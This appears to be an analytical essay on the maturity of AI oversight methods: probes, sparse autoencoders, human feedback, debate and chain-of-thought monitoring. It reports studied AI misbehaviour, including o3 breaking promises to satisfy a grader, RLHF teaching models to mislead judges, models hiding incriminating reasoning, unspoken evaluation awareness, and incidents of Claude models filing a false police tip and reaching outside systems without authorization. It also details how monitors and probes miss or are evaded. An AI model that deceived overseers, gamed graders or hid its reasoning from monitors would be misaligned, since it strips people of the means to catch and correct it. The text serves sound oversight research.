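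The opposite happened between 2025 and 2026, when sparse autoencoders did not recover their reputation. Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend them, wrote in May 2026 that optimism had faded and that people doubted their reliability. Yet by then Anthropic had used them on a full-size model in a real pre-release assessment, which supports level 6. Level 7 is defensible if the assessment counts as the operational environment. Strict assessors would want a record of how often the feature labels were right, and could refuse to go beyond level 4 without one. None of this changes the level for detecting deception. A feature called "strategic manipulation" can give an investigator a lead, but it is not a tested detector without a known rate of missed and false detections.

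The hype cycle placements also depend on what the label covers. Sparse autoencoders were falling out of favour in spring 2025, but investors were still funding interpretability as a whole. Longterm Wiki reports that Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million that April and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026. It also reports that MIT Technology Review named mechanistic interpretability a breakthrough technology for 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it. An analyst could therefore have left "interpretability" near the peak throughout, but would have had to move sparse autoencoders past it.

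Enthusiasm responded to evidence in 2025, but late and only by falling. It had risen in 2024, before anyone had fairly compared the method with simple ones, and it fell when those comparisons came out badly. The readiness level did not reflect those results. In 2026, low enthusiasm was a poor guide to whether a laboratory could find a use for the method.

Probes, by contrast, had good results without much excitement. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well theirs worked, so even specialists had expected too little. By the same criteria, their harmful-intent probe was at level 4 in March 2025. It had worked in the laboratory on unfamiliar data, but not yet under realistic conditions, such as when most prompts are harmless.

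### A good probe with mostly false alarms

Suppose a company runs a deception probe on a million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 99 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of its 10,098 alarms are real.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

*pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*))

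where *p* is the share of transcripts that are bad, *r* is the share of bad transcripts that the probe catches, and *f* is the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. With *r* at 99 percent and *f* at 1 percent, the answer depends almost entirely on *p*.

| Positive transcripts in a million | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430,000 | 425,700 | 5,700 | 99% |
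| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

The first row uses the 43 percent rate that Anthropic reported for evaluation awareness, and shows that the same error rates would be good enough for measuring something so common. The second row resembles a harder version of AxBench's detection test. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples per concept, so that only about 1 percent of the examples were positive. The ranking of the methods barely changed, but some of the weaker ones scored substantially lower. Deception in ordinary use may be far rarer than 1 percent.

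Even with an excellent AUROC, most of a probe's alarms can still be false. If every harmful prompt scores higher than 99.9 percent of the harmless ones, the AUROC is 0.999, the same as DeepMind's probe achieved on unfamiliar data. In a million prompts with 100 harmful ones, a threshold that catches all 100 would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 9 percent of the alarms would be real. DeepMind's probe may do better or worse, because different patterns of error can give the same AUROC.

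The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms in the original example to be real. DeepMind's unfamiliar test set contained only 3,850 examples, including the harmful ones, so a probe with that rate would probably raise no false alarms on it. A probe with a rate several times higher might not raise any either. Testers would need tens of thousands of ordinary transcripts to measure the rate.

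A readiness level does not reveal any of this, because a probe can meet the success criteria by achieving the 1 percent false-alarm rate its designers predicted. Assessors should treat the rarity of bad transcripts as one of the stresses that a relevant environment has to reproduce, but NASA's nine definitions do not require them to. Even at level 7, the share of alarms that are real would matter only if the company had made it a requirement. The hype cycle does not reveal the problem either, since people can be just as excited about a 99 percent detection rate whether or not they have done this calculation.

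A probe like this can still be very useful as a first filter. Its 10,098 alarms include 99 bad transcripts, whereas the same number of transcripts picked at random would include about one on average. At five minutes per transcript, staff could check the alarms in about 840 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours for the full million. A company could also have a slower, more expensive model check the alarms first. If that model catches 90 percent of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, it passes on about 89 bad transcripts and 100 good ones, so nearly half of the transcripts staff review are bad.

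That calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both mistakenly flag fiction about liars, for example, the second will pass on many of the first one's false alarms. The filter's false alarms also have to do little harm. Sending a transcript to a reviewer is a small burden, but a company that automatically suspended an account after each alarm would punish about 100 innocent users for every guilty one. And the second check cannot recover anything the probe missed, so the arrangement fails if a model has learned to evade the probe.

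### What would show that enthusiasm carried information

The history of one method cannot show whether enthusiasm is generally a good guide. A better test would cover perhaps 20 interpretability methods. The organizers would record each method's funding and its existing scores against strong, simple baselines, and ask researchers to forecast how well it would do on a fixed set of new tasks, such as finding planted objectives. Independent teams would then run those tasks. If the forecasts and funding predicted the results better than the existing scores did, enthusiasm would have carried information that the published evidence lacked.

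The teams would have to test the methods as they stood on the day of the forecasts. Popular methods attract money and skilled people, which can improve a method even if its admirers were wrong about it. If the teams waited a year and tested the improved versions, they could not tell whether a forecast came true because of good judgement or because of the added money and people.

We would learn more about sparse autoencoders by repeating the hidden-objective exercise than by running another steering benchmark. Many teams would investigate models, some with planted faults and some without. All the teams would have the same time, training data and other tools, but a random half would also get sparse autoencoders. If those teams found more of the planted faults without reporting more faults that weren't there, the hopes of 2024 would have been at least partly right, and the trough of disillusionment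 would have been a poor reason to stop working on the method.

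## Does wide use show that an oversight method works?

Almost every company that releases a language model trains it on human feedback. On both scales, the top level describes methods in established use. TRL 9 means proven operation, and the plateau at the end of the hype cycle means mainstream adoption. A manager might therefore trust human feedback more than debate, which researchers have tested but hardly anyone uses. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on why companies adopted human feedback and whether they would have noticed if it had failed.

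### Why nearly everyone uses human feedback

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes training on human feedback as a default ingredient of language models. It costs a moderate amount and can be added to other training. It also improves the product, because a model after only its first stage of training behaves erratically and follows instructions badly. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on the broader family of methods that adjust a model by rewarding or correcting its output.

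There is good evidence that the method makes models more helpful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For this claim, the method would be at level 9 by NASA's published criteria and on the plateau by Gartner's, though neither organization has rated it.

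Wide use of human feedback is little evidence that it keeps models honest when people cannot check them, because companies would use it for its commercial value whether or not it made models more honest.

Wen and colleagues tested something close to the second claim in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback, giving people a few minutes to judge them. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. People with more time might have caught more errors, but companies also collect ratings from people in a hurry.

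In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well. The scores come from an automated grader, and the researchers asked whether a model learns to do what its developers intend or what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two, because the model behaves the same way in both cases whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

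The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other. They trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, this was reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version from the same training run.

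| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues suspect that the many documents about honesty made the models somewhat more honest overall, so the differences are more informative than the separate rates. Later versions also sided more with the grader in 14 sets of coding tasks, where the documents concerned matters of taste such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. The researchers had also tried the method on models deliberately trained to please one authority, and it identified the right authority every time on short programming tasks.

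The training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so it did not directly test human feedback or the o3 that OpenAI released. But training on human feedback also rewards a model for scoring well with a grader, in this case the second model that predicts what people will prefer. If such training can produce a model that follows the grader, satisfied users are weak evidence of honesty, because a model that had only learned to win approval would satisfy them too.

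### Debate has results but few users

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. In the best-known experiments since then, the debaters have read a long story that the judge hasn't read. The judge has to pick the correct one of two answers to a question about the story, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

Michael and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had no help.

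| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 88% | 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Weaker language models | 76% | 48% with no help |

The gains in the last two rows look larger partly because the baseline is easier to beat. A judge who hasn't read the story and gets no help can do little better than guess, so almost any honest information would help. Comparing debate with a single adviser is fairer because it shows what the second debater adds.

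Hiding the story from the judge is also a stand-in for the real problem, in which the judge can see everything but is not capable enough to assess it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), included tasks such as mathematics and programming, where nothing was hidden and the judge was a weaker model. Debate still beat consultancy when the adviser might be assigned the wrong answer. Compared with a judge working alone, debate helped on the hidden-story tasks, but its results on the others were mixed. This is a serious limitation because those other tasks are closer to the ones that people want scalable oversight for.

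The 2025 debate papers that Arb Research lists include *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues. In the experiment, people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 or climate change judged factual claims 4 to 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after talking to a single AI system. The experiment is useful because real judges have prejudices, but experts already knew whether the claims were true.

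As of 2026, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a state-of-the-art language model. They also note that debate is expensive because it needs several AI agents, several rounds of argument and a human judge, although a model that imitates the judge could reduce the cost. By NASA's software descriptions, debate would be at level 4 at most, because the parts have worked together only in laboratories. By Gartner's signs of adoption, it would still be in the first phase eight years after it was proposed. Neither NASA nor Gartner has made these placements.

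Human feedback is much more widely used than debate, but this is weak evidence about how well either method works. Human feedback makes a model more helpful, which companies can sell, whereas debate makes an answer more expensive to produce when the customer may already find it acceptable. The experiments are a better reason for caution about debate, because they have not yet shown that it reliably helps a judge who lacks ability rather than information.

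### Chain-of-thought monitoring came into use within months

OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering in September 2024. By March 2025, Baker and colleagues at the company had tested a monitor for such reasoning, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger model that was learning to program, and looked for signs of cheating on the tests. It caught 95 percent of the most systematic cheats, compared with 60 percent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

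Five months later, OpenAI used the method in its assessment of GPT-5. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI reported signs of deception in 4.8 percent of responses from o3 and 2.1 percent of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version. Use on realistic traffic fits level 6, or level 7 if the monitor runs as part of the live service, though NASA has not rated the method.

The fall from 4.8 to 2.1 percent could mean that GPT-5 deceived people less, or that it wrote about its deceptions less often. It is hard to tell which without knowing how much of the relevant reasoning a model writes down, and measurements of that vary widely.

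In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the remaining cases, a monitor reading the reasoning would find no mention of the hint.

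However, a model can easily use a hint without writing down its reasoning, while it may be unable to carry out a complicated plan that way. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper, which Arb Research also lists, makes this point in its title, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. The 95 percent and 25 percent figures therefore don't contradict each other, because the detection rate depends on the misbehaviour. A monitor could be good at catching elaborate sabotage but poor at catching a subtle bias.

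The o3 experiments give a figure between these. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of the model wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Even if every transcript with writing about the grader also contained such an action, at least 18 percent of the transcripts with the action would contain no such writing. They also cite Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where the model had written nothing about it.

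*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a way to check whether a model's reasoning stays readable. A language model scores each chain of thought on "legibility", which is whether a person can follow it, and "coverage", which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers checked the scorer by deliberately damaging some chains of thought. Several leading models scored well on both measures on difficult problems.

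These scores describe how a model writes by default. Emmons and colleagues say the scores complement tests against a deliberately evasive model but cannot replace them. They also warn that changes in training or model design could make reasoning unreadable. Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for incriminating reasoning can teach it to misbehave without writing about it. A company could therefore monitor its models successfully for years and then find that the method no longer works on its next model. Most technologies at level 9 depend less on somebody else's design choices.

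### What a clean record proves

People notice when a bridge fails, but nothing alerts them when an oversight method misses a lie. So how long a method has been used matters less than how often and how well people have checked the outcomes.

Suppose a company checks *n* transcripts at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

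(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company can then say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 checks with no failures, that limit is about 0.1 percent.

That assumes that checks catch every failure. If they catch only a share *r* of failures, each check finds one with probability *rp* instead of *p*, and the limit rises to 3/(*rn*). With *r* at 0.5, 3,000 clean checks give a limit of 0.2 percent. The table shows how the limit rises as *r* falls. Its 95 and 25 percent rows are taken from the detection rates for cheating on tests and for mentioning a hint.

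| Share of failures that a check catches | Upper limit after 3,000 clean checks | Failures this allows in a million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.11% | About 1,050 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 25% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 100,000 |

A company that has never measured *r* cannot use the formula. A million conversations without a complaint may contain very few checks, because most users cannot tell whether an answer was deceptive.

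The checks may also not be independent. Suppose the 3,000 transcripts come from 30 tasks, each run 100 times, and the model does much the same thing on each run of a task. The company has then made closer to 30 checks than 3,000. With *r* at 0.5, the limit is 3/(0.5 × 30), or 20 percent, which is 100 times the limit for 3,000 independent checks.

A single value of *r* can hide a similar problem. If a monitor always catches crude lies and never catches subtle ones, testers who plant equal numbers of each will measure *r* as 0.5 and conclude that 3,000 clean checks limit the failure rate to 0.2 percent. But the checks limit only the rate of crude lies, to 0.1 percent, and set no limit on subtle ones. More checks by the same monitor will not help, because it will miss subtle lies every time. A different kind of check, such as a careful human review of a small sample, might catch them.

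### Seventy-two days to notice a police tip

In July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a site that collects information about unsolved killings, and the model filled in the site's form as though it might know something about a case.

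The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7. The company took 72 days to find the failure and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

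Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups this with other cases in which Claude sent sensitive forms, exploited basic software flaws or worked around restrictions. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it turned off internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

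A reviewer of the testing system in August would have found no known incident of this kind on July 18, even though the model had hidden nothing and the form was in the transcript. If an open failure can go unnoticed for ten weeks, the most recent ten weeks of any clean record are weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and failures that leave fainter traces could take longer to find. This single case doesn't establish how long detection usually takes, and other failures may have been found within hours.

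A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described another late discovery. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests, because a configuration error connected them to the real internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

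The mistake here was in choosing what to check. The 3/*n* rule applies only to the collection the checks were drawn from, so it could not have revealed anything about transcripts outside that collection.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, partly because finding the known incidents again tested the method. But the test was small, with only four incidents. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time, so *r* could be as low as 0.47 at the usual 95 percent confidence. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble any incidents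 the search missed.

### Faults that only operation reveals

Engineers who value operational experience can reasonably reply that laboratories test for failures somebody has thought of, while real use also exposes failures that nobody anticipated. Few people would have thought to test whether a model sends false murder tips. The configuration error that put Claude on the real internet was part of a working system, so studying the model alone would not have revealed it.

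In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A new reward based on human feedback, in the form of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, likely contributed to this behavior. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Once the update reached everyone, people complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

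So operation quickly revealed a fault that the tests had missed, but it was one that users could see and enjoyed posting about. A model that gave each user slightly biased advice, with nothing odd about any single answer, might have stayed in service much longer. Operation is therefore good at revealing failures that somebody can recognize, and a single confirmed failure can be decisive. If no failures appear, that is evidence for the method only to the extent that people have checked for them.

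Companies can improve their checks while a method is in use. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to test whether staff notice them. An AI company could similarly plant known bad transcripts in its live monitoring queue to measure *r* under real conditions. Each real incident would give it a more realistic example to plant. A year of operation with these tests would provide strong evidence about failures like the planted ones, unlike a year of waiting for complaints.

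### Failures that several methods share

No company relies on one method, and people often defend imperfect methods by arguing that several together can be safe. In Dung and Mai's example, one method that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a 1 percent risk. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided their failures are independent and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. If all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the risk is 10 percent, the same as with one of them alone.

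Combining methods helps much less when their failures partly share a cause. Suppose two methods each fail 10 percent of the time, and half of those failures come from a condition that occurs 5 percent of the time and makes both fail. Both then fail about 5.3 percent of the time, rather than the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent. Adding eight more methods with the same weakness would only lower this to about 5 percent. Each method would still get the same rating, because testing it alone cannot show which other methods would fail with it.

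To find out how much real methods overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe, including human feedback and debate. Of the other five, AI feedback replaces human ratings with ratings from a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Representation engineering finds and changes internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

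They then asked whether each of seven conditions gave a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. "Yes" in the table means that it did.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay for safety | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
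| Models pretend to be aligned early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

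Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that used all three would therefore have less protection than it might expect from three methods. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, the one in the last row, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. By that reasoning, an immature method can be more useful to a company than another mature one, because it might work when the rest fail. Neither scale measures this benefit, since both rate each technology by itself.

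The table is a theoretical analysis that Dung and Mai call exploratory, and some of its entries are debatable. The "no" for debate against models that pretend rests on mathematical results under idealized assumptions, and whether debate works in practice is still an open question. Dung and Mai also write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to pretence and collusion, although its entry in the table is "no" for both. A "yes" doesn't show how likely a failure is, so two techniques with the same answers could fail at very different rates.

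The analysis covers techniques for shaping a model, not monitoring, but the o3 experiments suggest a weakness that would affect both. Højmark and colleagues count the reward model used in training, the scorer in a safety test and the monitor of a deployed model as graders. A model that acts on its beliefs about what graders reward could do well with all three. Its developer might then report successful training, a good test score and no alerts from the monitor as separate evidence, even though all three results had the same explanation.

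If 30 companies train their models on human feedback, they all depend on people being able to tell a correct answer from a convincing one, so their use of the method does not amount to 30 independent tests. Where people cannot tell the difference, all 30 models may fail in the same way, and comparing the models would not reveal the failure.

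## Does a rating survive a change of model?

Every test described so far used particular models, and most of those models already have successors. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months. A company that has tested a deception probe on one model needs to know how much of the evidence applies to its successor.

NASA has a rule for a similar problem, the reuse of heritage technology, which is proven in one setting, in a new one. If both the architecture and the environment have changed, NASA initially drops the technology from level 9 to level 5. Assessors may raise it to 6 or 7 if they find the new setting close enough to the old one. NASA does this because adapting a proven system often takes new development, and teams that overlook this tend to rush the necessary steps.

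### The model is part of the environment

The environment a safety method has to work in is mostly the model, whereas a telescope mirror has to work in a cold vacuum. A probe reads activations that only that model produces, and a chain-of-thought monitor depends on how readable the model's reasoning is. In debate, the environment changes when the debaters become more persuasive and the judge stays the same. A relevant environment for a safety method therefore has to include the model that the company will deploy, or one that testers have shown to be similar in the ways that matter. It also has to include realistic inputs, the tools the model can use, and any ability the model has to recognise or evade the check.

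By that standard, NASA's default drop to level 5 is lenient. Level 5 means that software has performed as predicted in the relevant environment, which can't be true of a probe that nobody has run on the new model. The default makes more sense for a gyroscope, which relies on the same physics in any spacecraft.

Suppose a company uses a probe to flag personal data in a customer service model, and the probe reaches level 9 after a year of successful operation. The company then fine-tunes the model and connects it to a customer database. NASA has not rated such a probe, so the levels below come from applying its published criteria to this example.

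| Question | Answer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Are the architecture and environment the same? | No, the model's weights and tools have changed | 5 at first |
| What has the company built, and at what scale? | The finished software, at full size | Still 5 |
| Where has the company tested it? | Only on the old model | 4 on a strict reading |
| Does it meet its requirements on recorded traffic run through the new model? | Yes, including planted personal data | 6 |
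| Does it meet them on the live service? | Yes, in a trial without automatic action | 7 |

The database matters even if the probe reads the new activations perfectly, because it exposes the model to kinds of records that may not have been in the probe's training examples. NASA does not say how to measure whether a setting is "sufficiently close", so assessors need evidence about which changes make a method fail.

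### Frozen probes on changed models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and ran them on modified versions of the same models. Duan made 2,520 comparisons across four kinds of probe, up to twelve modifications, six layers and five training samples, and counted a drop in a probe's AUROC as large if it was at least 0.05.

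Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in 2 percent of comparisons. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43 percent, or 54 percent if the developer had quantized the model first. The result depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines all the modifications, and its last column uses Duan's cutoff for a probe that is no longer usable.

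| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

All of these comparisons come from two small models, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

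Fine-tuning usually preserves the information a probe needs but changes how the activations represent it. When Duan retrained 42 of the probes on the modified models, they regained a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without retraining them, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learning a mapping from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 comparisons that needed it. A repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the probes for personal data and harmful requests regained nearly all of what they had lost.

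Tsatsos (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to a chat version of each model and to a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Tsatsos used the same set of prompts as Duan's most stable probe. A probe for personal data might not have transferred as well.

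The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can also rise while AUROC stays stable. Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful on the base models, and 38 to 68 percent on the reasoning models at the same threshold. A company that relied on the base-model rate after switching to the reasoning model would have had many more false alarms than it expected.

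Neither study offers a way to judge closeness without running the probe. Tsatsos measured how far the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated inside each model, but the angle did not predict the change in performance. Duan had more success with a statistical model that used information available before the update. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the actual changes (1 would be a perfect ordering). The predictions are good enough to decide which probes to retest first, but Duan warns against using them instead of retesting.

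Fine-tuned models inherit much of their internal layout from the original, but separately trained models do not. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same depth and width, and the probes did no better than chance.

They then tried describing each example by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference examples. This gives a list of the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another model without new labels. The table shows how well such probes detected unsafe answers to prompts from two datasets.

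| Where the probe ran | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another model in the original group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Within the original group of models, the probes kept about 85 percent of their advantage over chance. Two of the three outside models gave much worse results, although the BeaverTails figures for all three are uncertain because those models rarely gave unsafe answers. On another task, predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a maths problem, a transferred probe scored 0.52 and one trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the model contained relevant information that the transferred probe did not detect.

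Size alone seems to matter less. On exam questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 when moved to one with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one scored near chance, and even a probe trained on the smaller model did poorly there.

A probe can fail on new data even if the model stays the same. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on three unfamiliar datasets. Restricting the probes to a few well-chosen directions in the activations made them perform nearly as well as probes trained on the new data. But when a language model chose the directions from their descriptions, it closed 78 percent of the gap on a test about insider trading and only 25 percent on a test of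 sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Giving a model new tools probably causes the same problem, since tools introduce unfamiliar text and actions.

### Planted and unplanned misbehaviour

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that testers often cannot tell when misbehaviour has arisen naturally, so researchers train models, called model organisms, to misbehave in known ways. A method that passes tests on model organisms still has to work on misbehaviour that nobody planted, which is another change of environment.

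Planted behaviour may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviour and found that training on a narrow topic leaves traces in the activations that tools can detect. Behaviour that develops during ordinary training may leave fainter traces.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by giving small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then asked whether an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, could help an investigator identify the quirk. It succeeded 41 percent of the time on average. The rate was 11 percent when the researchers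 had mixed the quirk into one stage of the model's normal training, and 16 percent when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers.

These results suggest that many published tests overstate how well the tools work, but tests can also understate it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. Among 19 models from the same collection, a simple tool that translates activations into words worked better on the less damaged ones, and its success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. A poor result on a badly damaged model may therefore understate how well the tool could work on an undamaged one.

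Artificial tests can overrate or underrate a tool, so assessors can't correct for them by subtracting a level. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models that differ in training method, data and architecture. Their own models had about a billion parameters and no dangerous behaviors, so a tool that passed all their tests would still need testing on a model closer to a commercial one.

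### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can also change from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 percent. But the rate at which the models mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, so somebody who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. A test environment can therefore become less relevant with a new release even if nobody changes the test.

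A model's awareness that it is being tested has varying effects on its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing this awareness sometimes made misbehaviour more likely. But Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open models in which adding or removing written statements of awareness had at most a small effect on the answers. The two findings are compatible, because a model may act on awareness that it doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

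Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether interpretability tools could detect a model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to a multiple-choice exam and 14.8 percent of answers in ordinary conversations. It appeared in only 5 percent of answers to one set of harmful requests, so the model was mainly recognising prompts that look like exam questions.

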